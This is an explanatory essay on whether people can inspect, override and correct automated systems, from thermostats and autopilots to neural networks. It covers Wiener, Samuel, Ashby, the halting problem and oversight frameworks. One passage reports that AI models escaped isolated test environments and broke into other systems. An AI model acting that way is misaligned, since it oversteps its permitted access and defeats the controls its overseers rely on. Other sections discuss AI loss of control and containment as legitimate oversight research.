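# Can people inspect and correct automated systems that only follow their code?

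## What it takes to inspect, override and correct an automated system

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a thermostat, an autopilot, payroll software or a chatbot. The common reassurance that people can always understand and correct these systems, because they only follow code that people wrote, needs its own evidence. The fact that people wrote the code explains where a system's behaviour comes from, but it doesn't show that people can understand and correct the system later, often in a hurry.

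The reassurance that a machine can only do what people tell it to is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything. "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform," she wrote, in a passage reproduced on the University of St Andrews' *Ada Lovelace* page. Her claim limits what the engine could do, but leaves open whether the people giving the orders would foresee the results or could halt the engine in time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel later argued over this question. The investor Marc Andreessen used Lovelace's idea to counter fears of an AI catastrophe. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him describing AI as code "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by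 people", but building, owning and using code does not guarantee control over it.

Some versions of the claim are about blame. May (2026), in *There is no rogue AI, only rogue program directors*, a reader's letter to the Los Angeles Times, argues that technology executives direct the programming and use of AI and are therefore responsible for its output. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI can’t really “go rogue”* (2026), the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli objects to the phrase "going rogue" because humanlike language about machines hides their makers' role. Both may well be right, but that would not show that people can correct these systems, since a company can be wholly to blame for releasing a machine that nobody can stop.

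Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, expects AI to become harder to control as it becomes more capable. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that he said this at a conference, weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped isolated test environments and broken into other systems. His forecast is mostly about machines that do not exist yet, and he told the conference that the future is very uncertain. Like Andreessen, he treats control as a single thing that people either have or lack. Treating it as three separate abilities is more useful: inspecting a system, overriding it and correcting it.

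### A thermostat with one rule

A thermostat's whole program might be to switch the heater on when the temperature reading is below 19 degrees and off otherwise. If an installer has fixed the sensor beside a sunny window, it might read 23 degrees on a bright winter day, and the heater will stay off while the people at the far end of the room sit in 15 degrees.

To *inspect* a system is to find out what it is doing and why, well enough to tell whether it is wrong. For the thermostat, that takes the rule, the current reading and a second thermometer. The rule alone is not enough, because the thermostat follows it perfectly and the rule itself is sound, but it does not suit the room with the sensor where it is. To *override* a system is to stop it while it runs or replace its action with a human one, as when somebody turns the heater on by hand. To *correct* a system is to change it so that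 the fault does not recur, which moving the sensor to an inside wall would do. If somebody only turned the heater on by hand, the room would be cold again on the next sunny morning.

People can have any one of these abilities without the others. A tenant with a thermometer and a copy of the rule can inspect a thermostat, but can't override or correct it if the landlord keeps the controls in a locked cupboard. A guest who unplugs an overheating heater has overridden it without knowing what went wrong or whether it is safe to plug in again. A manufacturer that sends out new software every night can correct ten thousand thermostats, but may be unable to switch off the one that is overheating a nursery this afternoon. A repairer can even correct a system without inspecting it, by replacing the old unit, but can't be sure this will work. A new unit fixes a fault inside the old one, but if the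 problem was the unit's position beside a window, the room will stay just as cold.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a way to give input that the workplace disregards by default. Even a working override may fail if the person has only a fraction of a second to use it.

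Sometimes a system's code prevents people from overriding it. In 1994 the crew of a China Airlines Airbus tried to continue a landing at Nagoya after the aircraft's go-around mode, which aborts a landing, had come on. The designers had programmed the autopilot not to give way to the pilots' controls in that mode. The autopilot followed its code throughout, and its inputs conflicted with the crew's until the aircraft stalled and crashed. Engineers later corrected the system by changing the program so that manual input would prevail.

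### What oversight needs

Researchers use "human oversight" to mean people supervising a system to reduce its risks. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. In the summer of 2025, specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week on the subject at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the seminar's official report, names a general framework as the seminar's main outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out that framework.

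They distinguish three jobs an overseer might have. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, the person picks out bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In the most demanding job, which they call synergy, the person intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts right ones well enough that human and machine together outperform either alone. They say error detection requires errors that people can detect, people able to recognise them, and interventions that work. These requirements also make sense for automated systems more generally.

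To detect an error, an overseer first needs some sign of it. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a tool that marks suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head. A false alarm is easy to see because a radiologist can look at the marked spot, but a missed bleed produces no mark. A radiologist who opens only the marked scans will never see the missed bleeds, which are the tool's most dangerous errors, however skilled she is. Signs can also arrive too late, or be scattered across several computer systems so that nobody sees them together.

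Somebody then has to notice the sign among everything else on the screen and judge correctly how serious it is. Whether they do depends on their training, their experience, the design of the display and what they already believe about the system. The radiologist needs to be able to read the scan without the tool's help.

An intervention works if it is available when needed and deals with the risk at hand, but any harm it causes also matters. Suppose a hospital can switch off its scan-reading tool but has nobody on the night shift who could take over the work. Switching it off may then do more harm than leaving it on.

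The fourth condition is authority to act. Gaube and colleagues include it, in the sense of access or permission, under the overseer's capability, along with skill, willingness and awareness of the situation. It is listed separately here because it can be missing when every other condition is met, as the example of the tenant with the thermometer shows. An organisation can also grant or withdraw it by memo, without changing the system or retraining anyone. Formal permission may not be enough. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand if they think they could not explain themselves well, though the researchers did not measure this.

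Inspection requires detectable errors and people who can recognise them. Override and correction each require a working way to intervene and the authority to use it, but the interventions usually differ, and the authority often belongs to different people. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which a radiologist changes the report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which a designer follows the tool over many cases and eventually retrains it. The radiologist's change protects that patient, but the tool may make the same mistake on the next similar scan unless she also reports the error and someone with access to the tool acts on it.

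The framework is a proposal, and its developers did not test whether organisations that use their template catch more errors. They filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example exposed a danger that it would be unclear which of two appointed overseers was responsible. The conditions are best treated as a checklist for when oversight has failed.

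Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have enough causal power over it, knowledge of the situation and control over their own actions. On that view, May's argument about blame cannot use responsibility to establish control, because a person must have control before they can be responsible. Executives may still be responsible for releasing a system, because they controlled that earlier decision.

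### Approving each action, or watching and stepping in

How hard the four conditions are to meet depends a good deal on the person's role in the machine's work. Engineers speak of *supervisory control* when a person sets goals, watches the automation and steps in when needed. The machine runs a fast loop alone, repeatedly measuring, comparing the measurement with the goal and acting. The person runs a slower loop around it, giving occasional instructions and reading the machine's reports. A householder who sets a thermostat to 19 degrees is a supervisor in this sense, and may glance at the dial twice a day while the heater switches forty times.

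When a machine handles the time-critical feedback itself, communication delays matter less. Designers can also automate the manageable part of a job and leave the awkward cases to a person. The drawback is that the machine may have acted many times before anybody checks it.

Current policy discussion has terms for the different roles a person can have in overseeing an automated system. The programme for *Oversee me when you should, if you can*, a workshop at the European data protection conference CPDP, lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command models. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and may step in. A person in command decides whether to use the system and for what.

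An action waits for an approver's consent, but it goes ahead unless a watcher intervenes. The approver therefore always gets a chance to stop a mistake, but has to keep pace with the work. At 120 cases an hour, there are 30 seconds for each, and the approver can end up clicking "approve" with little scrutiny. A watcher has no queue to clear but faces a stricter deadline, because they must notice the problem, decide what to do and act between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Boredom makes this harder. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind wanders. For systems made up of many interacting AI agents, Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may not be feasible, and that people may have to set limits before the system starts work.

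### Written rules and learned weights

The thermostat is a *fixed-code system*: rules that people wrote set its behaviour. A neural network is a *learned model*, whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set by training. These numbers are its *weights*. The thermostat itself can serve to show the difference, rebuilt as about the smallest network possible. Its program now multiplies the temperature T by a number w, adds a number b, and applies one test:

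*heater on if w × T + b > 0*

With w = −1 and b = 19, the heater comes on below 19 degrees, as before. With w = 1 and b = −19, the same program turns the heater on only when the room is already warmer than 19 degrees. Someone who had read the program but not the two numbers could not tell which of these the thermostat would do.

In a real network, a training program sets the weights. It runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. People choose the examples, the measure of error and the size of the network, but not the value of any particular weight.

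Anyone can work out what two weights do. A small network that sorts images of handwritten digits, with 784 input pixels, 128 units in the middle and ten outputs, has 101,770 adjustable numbers. Its program still fits on a page as a list of multiplications and additions with a simple function in between. Large models have billions of weights, and a person reading one per second without stopping would need almost 32 years to get through the first billion. Even then, hardly any of those numbers would mean much alone, because the output depends on how they combine.

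A thermostat and a large neural network both follow their code. Knowing this helps someone inspect the thermostat, because the condition for heating is written in its program. For the network, this knowledge establishes only that the computer performs the arithmetic in the stated order.

Override differs least between a thermostat and a neural network. Cutting the power stops either one, provided somebody notices the trouble in time and can reach every machine the network runs on. Inspection differs a great deal, because no line of the network's program contains the rule that produced a given output. Researchers have to reconstruct that rule from the network's behaviour or from its internal workings (the second approach is called *interpretability*). Correction also differs, because there is no faulty line to rewrite. The remedies that Gaube and colleagues list include modifying the model,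 retraining it completely, changing the data that feed it and adding a human check. They also point out that a model's performance can drift over time, and that signs of trouble may appear only in totals over many cases. Even a network whose weights stay constant can get worse at its job because conditions no longer match its training examples.

Written code can also be hard to inspect. A fixed-code system can run to millions of lines that no single person has ever read, with rules that interact in ways their writers did not plan. But someone wrote every rule and could have given a reason for it, which gives an inspector somewhere to start. The claim that people can inspect and correct a system because it only follows its code is therefore strongest for fixed-code systems. If people fail to inspect and correct even those, the fact that a learned model also runs on code offers little reassurance.

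Several kinds of evidence bear on whether people can inspect and correct automated systems. Theoretical arguments can identify limits that hold for any controller, but not how often people run into them. Studies of programmers measure how long skilled people take to understand and change written code, usually in programs much smaller than the ones that cause disasters. Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation can separate cause from coincidence by varying one factor at a time, but the tasks are short and the stakes low. Accident investigations and public inquiries cover cases with real stakes, and often record who knew what and when, but they seldom examine cases where someone prevented a failure. Field data on people overruling algorithms cover ordinary working days, but often don't show whether the person or the algorithm was right. With neural networks, researchers can alter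 the weights directly and observe the effect. This is about as close to a clean test of inspection and correction as anyone can get, provided that results from the models they study carry over to the ones in use.

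## The theoretical arguments of Wiener, Samuel and Ashby

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers better than he could. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) cited such programs as evidence that people can lose effective control of machines they have built. Samuel published a reply four months later. By then the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had proved a limit on what any controller, human or machine, can achieve. None of the three measured how well people supervise machines, so their arguments concern what control requires and provide little evidence of how often people have it.

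### How the checkers program learned

To choose a move, Samuel's program listed its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on for several moves ahead. It could not follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it stopped partway and scored each position it had reached by multiplying features of the board by weights and adding the results. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program, and played the move that guaranteed the best score.

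In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel describes giving his program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. The program worked out from play how to weight the features and whether each was good or bad for the player, since Samuel had specified neither.

Suppose the two sides have equal pieces and only two features count. One is mobility, the number of moves open to the program minus the number open to its opponent. The other is control of the centre, counted the same way.

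*score = m × mobility + c × centre*

The program starts with a mobility weight of m = 2 and a centre weight of c = 1. Move A gives it a mobility lead of 3 and a centre lead of −1, which scores 6 − 1 = 5. Move B gives it a mobility lead of 0 and a centre lead of 2, which scores 2, so the program plays A. It then searches several moves further and calculates that the position is worth about 1. The estimate of 5 was too high because of the mobility term, so the program lowers m to 1 and raises c to 2. Move A now scores 3 − 2 = 1 and move B scores 4, so the program will play B the next time it faces this choice.

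The real program drew on a list of 38 features and needed many games to settle its weights, but the principle was the same. Samuel wrote the rule for changing the weights, and the games determined their values. The result was a learned model small enough for a person to read.

Samuel reported that his checkers program needed only 8 or 10 hours of machine play to outplay him. Wiener put the figure for such programs at 10 to 20 hours. In *God and Golem, Inc*, his later book on machines and religion, Wiener adds that Samuel was not a checkers expert to begin with and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice. A later version was much stronger, but Samuel concedes in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it still could not outplay masters.

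Samuel could no longer predict his program's moves, but he could still inspect, override and correct it by printing out the weights, stopping it in the middle of a game and rewriting it afterwards. Wiener therefore overstates the loss when he says that a program that beats its programmer has escaped his "completely effective control". Being unable to predict the moves doesn't matter in a board game, because a bad move does no harm and the programmer has hours to think about it. Wiener's stronger argument is about machines that leave people less time to think.

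### Wiener on understanding that comes too late

Wiener wanted to refute a popular argument. He wrote that people assume nothing can come out of a machine that has not gone into it, and conclude that its operation is "at any time open to human interference". People now offer nearly the same reassurance about systems that only follow their code.

Wiener granted that people might, in principle, be able to comprehend the behaviour of any machine they built "sooner or later". But he argued that this could take as long as the machine's own run, or even years or generations. Machines already worked much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so a machine might finish its job long before anyone understood how it had done it. People could still criticise the machine then, but too late for the criticism to help.

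Wiener gave the example of a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall. A car travelling at 20 metres a second reaches a wall 25 metres away in 1.25 seconds. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car will hit the wall before the driver touches the brake, however good the brake is.

Wiener argued that learning makes the delay worse because the designer and operator no longer effectively understand many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. This makes it harder for them to foresee trouble while the machine is running and they can still prevent it.

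Wiener also argued that people with a working off switch still need timely information about the machine to know when to use it. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because the brain doesn't receive information about where the limbs are. If the machine handles its data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The sorcerer's apprentice, who has set a broom to carry water and can't stop it, might drown while he looks up the spell in his master's library.

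Wiener wrote no formula, but a shorthand for his argument is:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm*

If the left side is larger, people lose control in practice, even though they could have understood and stopped the machine given more time. In one of his examples, a program maximises a bottle factory's output, and the unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the stockpile would ruin him in eight months. The sales figures take three months to reach him, his accountants take four months to work out that the slump is not seasonal, and closing the line takes two weeks. He stops production after seven and a half months and survives. If the factory doubles its output and the stockpile would ruin him in four months, he goes bankrupt even though he responds just as quickly. People can therefore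 lose control of even a slow process if it does its damage before they can respond.

The shorthand also shows how inspection, override and correction differ. Inspection takes up the time to notice a problem and the time to understand it. A person can override a system without most of that understanding, if stopping is safe and they can tell that something is wrong. Correction only has to come before the next harm, not the first. A payroll office can survive a wrong payday and fix the program by the end of the month. Wiener worried about machines that might decide when to launch nuclear weapons, because nobody could collect enough experience of real war to correct the program before humanity was probably gone.

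Even the person who wrote a small program can take years to understand it. In a draft epilogue to the checkers research, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), Samuel wrote that two assumptions behind the earlier work now appeared untenable. By then, nobody had worked actively on the program for some ten years, though the delay did no damage.

Designers can shorten the time people take to notice a problem by adding an alarm, or lengthen the time before it causes harm by limiting how much a machine may do before someone approves its work. Wiener emphasized an earlier step, choosing the machine's purpose. If people can't interfere once a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

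Wiener's reasoning is hard to fault, but his conclusion is conditional. He showed that control fails if people are too slow, but he gave no measurements of how slow they are or how quickly real machines do harm. His evidence was the checkers programs, and the rest was fable and imagined cases. Later support came from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who made a similar point about people who have to check a computer's decisions in real time, and from the case of the trading firm Knight Capital, which understood its faulty software only after its losses had accumulated.

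### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* in September 1960. In extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those by rules the programmer also wrote. He writes that to believe anything else is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

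Wiener could accept nearly all of this and keep his argument. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's intentions come from, while Wiener's is about whether people find out what the machine is doing in time to stop it. A result can be "derived" from a programmer's rule without the programmer knowing what it is. In the two-term example, the weights m = 1 and c = 2 follow strictly from the programmer's rule and the games played, but the programmer did not choose them and would not know them without looking. Similarly, the thousandth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, but people who know the definition still have to calculate the digit. Wiener gave much the same answer in his book. He wrote that it is true "in one sense" that the designer built in the machine's cunning, but that a designer who had foreseen all its new habits should have had no trouble beating it.

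Samuel's reply is more effective against another part of Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever slaves in Rome who ended up dominating their masters, and he took seriously the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. A slave has wishes that conflict with the master's, so the comparison fails, at least for the machines of 1960, if Samuel was right that a machine has no wishes of its own. Wiener's argument about time still holds, because a bottle factory can ruin its owner without wanting anything. None of the extracts from Samuel's reply deals with timing.

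Samuel maintained his position in later writing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later attitude as "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in draft comments he wrote for the mathematician P. R. Masani on one of Wiener's earlier papers. He thought that Wiener's fears had turned out largely unjustified and that computers had done a great deal of good.

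Neither man had offered evidence on this point in 1960. The two decades without the disasters Wiener feared are evidence, but only about the computers of those decades and the jobs people gave them. One of Samuel's drafts also lists a million-fold lead in speed among the computer's advantages over the brain. Wiener had argued from this lead that understanding would come too late, but Samuel does not connect the two in his drafts.

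Wiener and Samuel agreed more than their tone suggests, since both blamed people for whatever went wrong with machines. Samuel endorsed a remark in Wiener's earlier paper that the dangers of machines were those of human stupidity in material form. In a 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that people could keep machines under control if they used them to extend their own powers, but that those who left everything to the machine would have only themselves to blame for the trouble. Like present-day arguments about blame, this view does not settle whether people can control machines.

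### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A controller can be quick enough and still fail because it has too few different responses. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) treats control as a two-player game played on a table of outcomes. One player chooses a row, which represents a disturbance. The regulator sees the disturbance and chooses a column, which represents a response. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome.

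For example, a heater might have three settings, which warm a room by 2, 5 or 8 degrees. Cold spells come in nine strengths, which cool the room by 1 to 9 degrees. Each cell in the table below shows how far the room ends up above or below the temperature its occupants want, with the best result for each cold spell in bold.

| Cold spell cools the room by | Low setting (+2) | Medium setting (+5) | High setting (+8) |
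|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **+1** | +4 | +7 |
| 2 | **0** | +3 | +6 |
| 3 | **−1** | +2 | +5 |
| 4 | −2 | **+1** | +4 |
| 5 | −3 | **0** | +3 |
| 6 | −4 | **−1** | +2 |
| 7 | −5 | −2 | **+1** |
| 8 | −6 | −3 | **0** |
| 9 | −7 | −4 | **−1** |

Even with the best setting every time, the nine cold spells lead to three different outcomes: a degree too warm, exactly right and a degree too cold. No way of choosing settings can produce fewer than three, because nine cold spells share three settings, so at least one setting must deal with three or more of them. Each setting produces a different temperature for each cold spell, so those cold spells end in at least three different temperatures.

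This is the *law of requisite variety*, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. With r disturbances and c responses, there must be at least r/c outcomes, on the condition that no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

*V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)*

In bits, where one bit is one yes-or-no choice, the heater's figures are 3.170 − 1.585 = 1.585. If the disturbances stay the same, only adding responses can lower this minimum. With one setting the heater would leave nine outcomes, and with nine well-chosen settings it could leave one.

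The law sets a minimum number of outcomes, but a regulator may be unable to achieve it. Ashby's example also has nine disturbances and three responses, but no choice of responses reduces the number of outcomes below five. One disturbance in his table leads to the same result whatever the regulator does, and another has possible results that no other disturbance produces.

Ashby treated the law as mathematics, writing that it "owes nothing to experiment". No new device can overcome it, just as none could arrange three objects in a square. People can learn only from experience whether a real situation resembles the table, and in particular whether it meets the condition about repeated outcomes.

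Ashby also concluded that a regulator's capacity to control cannot exceed its capacity to carry information from the disturbance to the response, which links his law to Wiener's ataxic patient. In one of his exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds at most, and one of fifty rudder positions every second. That comes to about 6.3 bits a second, a rough upper limit on the disturbances that the crew can fully counter by these means. A person who approves or rejects 120 cases an hour sends one bit every 30 seconds. This may be enough if the machine handles nearly everything correctly on its own, but otherwise the person cannot make up for much.

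Good automation also makes it harder for the people who depend on it to tell what conditions it is handling. Ashby pointed out that someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can't tell whether it is hot outside, and that passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot can't tell whether the air is rough. The steadier the result, the less an overseer can learn from it about those conditions, so an overseer who watches only the result may get no warning before the machine reaches its limits. The overseer would also need to see how hard the machine is working.

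### Why a stop button can be enough

A stop button has only two states, but it can deal with many different faults. An overseer who stops a paper shredder gets the same acceptable outcome, a stationary shredder, whichever of nine faults it had. The simple form of Ashby's law would instead give a minimum of five outcomes, because the overseer has nine faults to deal with and can only let the machine run or stop it.

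The button doesn't contradict the law, because stopping gives the same outcome for many different disturbances, which breaks the law's condition. Ashby covered such cases. If one response can give the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum falls from r/c to r/(k × c). For the shredder, k is 9, so the law no longer requires more than one outcome. Ashby also defined success as keeping the outcome within an acceptable set, so a regulator doesn't have to produce one exact result.

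Two states are therefore enough only if stopping is always acceptable. A train can halt for most faults, but a driver whose train catches fire in a tunnel may need to keep going until the train is out of the tunnel. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its crew need a different response for each kind of trouble and the knowledge to choose among them. A hospital that can't spare its scan-reading tool at night is in a similar position.

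Even a perfect stop button doesn't solve Wiener's problem, because somebody has to know when to press it, and pressing it doesn't correct the fault. To repair the shredder, a technician has to find out which of the nine faults occurred and apply the right remedy, so requisite variety constrains correction more than override. The closest equivalent to a stop button for correction is a *rollback*, which replaces a faulty version of a system with an earlier one. The same response works for many faults, if the earlier version is still acceptable and does not share the fault.

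People often quote the law without its condition, saying that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever it controls. The systems theorists Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, write that this stronger version "does not hold in general", because it ignores buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances without an active response. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. If the stronger version were true, human oversight of complicated machines would look hopeless.

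Ashby and Roger Conant later proved a theorem usually summarized as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that an overseer needs an explanation of how a machine works to control it. The usual objection is that it uses "model" in a very thin sense. Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest of the best possible regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system. The list of bold cells in the heater table does that: low for cold spells of 1 to 3 degrees, medium for 4 to 6, and high for 7 to 9. The list counts as a model, though it contains nothing about walls, windows or why the weather turned cold. If stopping were the best response in every state, "always stop" would count as a model too.

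### Programs that no general test can judge

Wiener was willing to suppose that people could eventually understand any machine. Alan Turing's 1936 result on the *halting problem* limits even this. He showed that no single method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

One version of his argument supposes that a tester always gives the right answer about whether a program will stop. A programmer writes a new program that passes its own text to the tester and then does the opposite of the answer. The program runs for ever if the answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it runs for ever". The tester is wrong either way, so no tester can always be right. *Rice's theorem* extends this result to every question about what programs do, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. It does not cover questions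 about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied the halting problem to the control of a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than people. They considered a test that would block any program that was going to harm humans and let all others run. They then imagined a program that runs another program, T, and then does something harmful, so that it causes harm only if T stops. A perfect test for harm would therefore reveal whether T stops, and no test can do that for every T.

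The proof is valid for arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. No theorem establishes this assumption. They also require a test that is always right and never answers "can't tell". An overseer might accept a test that approves some safe programs and rejects all others, including many harmless ones. The theorem does not rule out such a test, although the test might reject most of the programs people want to use.

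Real computers have limited memory, which removes the problem in theory, because a program must then either stop or return to a state it has been in before. This helps little in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Even very small programs can be hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues describe the search for "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that leave the most marks on a blank tape before stopping. In one class, each program has only ten rules. Researchers found the record holder in 1989, and it runs for 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, researchers believed that about 40 programs in the class would never stop, but they could not yet prove it. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed the proofs in 2024, 35 years after the record holder was found.

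The lack of a general method doesn't make any particular program impossible to analyze. Engineers who want certainty can write programs with a proof in mind, a practice called *formal verification*. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved that its code does what its specification requires, and a computer checked the steps of the proof. CompCert, a compiler that translates programs into machine code, comes with a proof that the translation preserves what the original program does. People know more about these fixed-code systems than almost anyone knows about ordinary software.

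Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works, citing its use in train scheduling. They object that it covers only highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligent machine would need the freedom to tackle problems such as epidemics and climate change. If they are right, people have to trade a machine's capability against their ability to prove how it will behave, but a designer could still choose a less capable machine that can be verified.

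A proof of this kind is also limited because it shows only that the code matches the specification, and the specification may be wrong. Even if someone had proved that the thermostat by the sunny window followed its rule, the room would have stayed cold. Wiener's warning about putting a "colorful imitation" of the real purpose into a machine applies equally to verified software.

### Cybernetics in current work on AI oversight

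Researchers have recently returned to these ideas to explain what it would mean to lose control of AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably attain them. On their account, this requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, as well as requisite variety and goals that fit together. They conclude that people can lose control through AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and without the AI gaining any control itself. Wiener's factory owner lost control in a similar way with a bottling line.

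Their framework is conceptual, and Ashby's proof does not cover all of it. They count too little reaction time as one form of insufficient variety, which conveniently brings Wiener's problem and Ashby's under one heading. This is a reasonable analogy, but Ashby's theorem does not cover a regulator that responds late. His table does not represent time, and the regulator always detects the disturbance and responds before the outcome occurs.

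Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that an occasional audit is the wrong kind of instrument for AI agents that keep choosing new courses of action, because the auditor acts once and the agents act continuously. He bases this argument on requisite variety, but calls it "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". A proof would need to list the disturbances and the auditor's responses, and check that Ashby's condition holds. Janssen applies the Conant-Ashby theorem only to supervisors who can still affect what happens next, not to evaluators who only review past events.

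His main claim, which he reaches by deduction, is that no amount of study can recover from a record what the record does not contain. For example, two AI agents work in the same firm, one with permission to read confidential files about a deal and the other with permission to send messages to the trading desk. The firm forbids only the passage of information from the files to the desk. A log that lists only actions will show the same read and send whether or not the information leaked. A log may likewise show that an action took place without showing whether anyone had the authority and the time to prevent it. Wiener's ataxic patient similarly lacked a signal that distinguishes one situation from another.

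The deduction holds for logs as bare as the ones Janssen describes. He acknowledges that his criterion may be trivial if the logs firms keep already record the source and legal category of each piece of information. He has planned an experiment with three panels of experts to test this, but has not yet reported any results. One panel would get the bare log, the second would also get the sources, and the third would get both the sources and the legal categories. He would compare how many of the questions each panel answered correctly.

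## Studies of programmers reading and changing code

Professional programmers work in close to the best conditions for human control of an automated system. They can read every line of a program, run it as often as they like, stop it safely on their own machines and change it when they find a fault. They usually have hours or days to think, so Wiener's worry about speed hardly applies. If people can reliably understand and repair fixed-code systems anywhere, programmers should be able to do so under these conditions.

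### Weizenbaum and Naur on lost understanding

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought that many large programs were already beyond anyone's understanding. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described systems that teams of programmers had patched together over years. By the time an organisation depended on such a system, most of the programmers had left, and nobody who remained could explain how all of it worked. As a result, nobody could know the criteria behind the system's decisions or make a large change without risking disabling it permanently.

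In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers' main product is a theory in their own heads. Someone who has the theory knows how the program relates to the work it supports, why each part is the way it is, and how to change it to meet a new demand. The code and its documentation record only some of this knowledge.

Naur's best example is a compiler that one team wrote and handed to another, which wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second team had the annotated code, long design notes and personal advice from the first team. They still proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, even though the documentation discussed the features they needed. The first team saw the problem at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the structure.

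Naur and Weizenbaum would both expect trouble with an old program whose builders have left. If the builders still work on it, Naur would expect them to repair it well, and newcomers to do worse even with the same code and plenty of time. Weizenbaum stressed size and years of patching, so he would expect even long-serving staff to struggle to explain the whole program or change it substantially. Neither measured how often programmers had these problems.

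### Time spent understanding, and repairs that fail

*Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia et al., 2018) recorded the computer activity of 78 professional developers on seven real projects, for a total of 3,148 working hours. The study separated comprehension from navigation, editing and other activities, and counted reading in a web browser as well as in a code editor. Comprehension took up about 58% of the developers' time, and senior developers spent a smaller share on it than junior ones. The study doesn't show how often developers understood the code, because someone who read a page without following it would have produced much the same data.

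In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin and colleagues sampled fixes for faults found after release in four large operating systems: Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and affected users. About 43% of the faulty fixes they examined caused crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

Faults in how simultaneous operations interact were the hardest to repair, and 39% of the fixes for them were wrong. These faults include *race conditions*, which appear only when events happen in a particular order or time window, as in the Therac-25 radiation machine. A programmer can read each line correctly and still miss a race condition, because the fault depends on when the lines run relative to each other. If each attempt to fix such a fault independently had a 39% chance of failing, about 15% of the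 faults would remain after two attempts.

Yin and colleagues also found that programmers who had never touched the files made 27% of the faulty fixes. Naur would have expected something like this, although the figure needs to be compared with the share of correct fixes that newcomers made. Most of the sampled repairs worked, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Weizenbaum, but small fixes don't test his claim about large changes. A programmer who has the code, the skill and the authority to correct a fault can still introduce a new one, which is a practical problem for people who rely on the repair.

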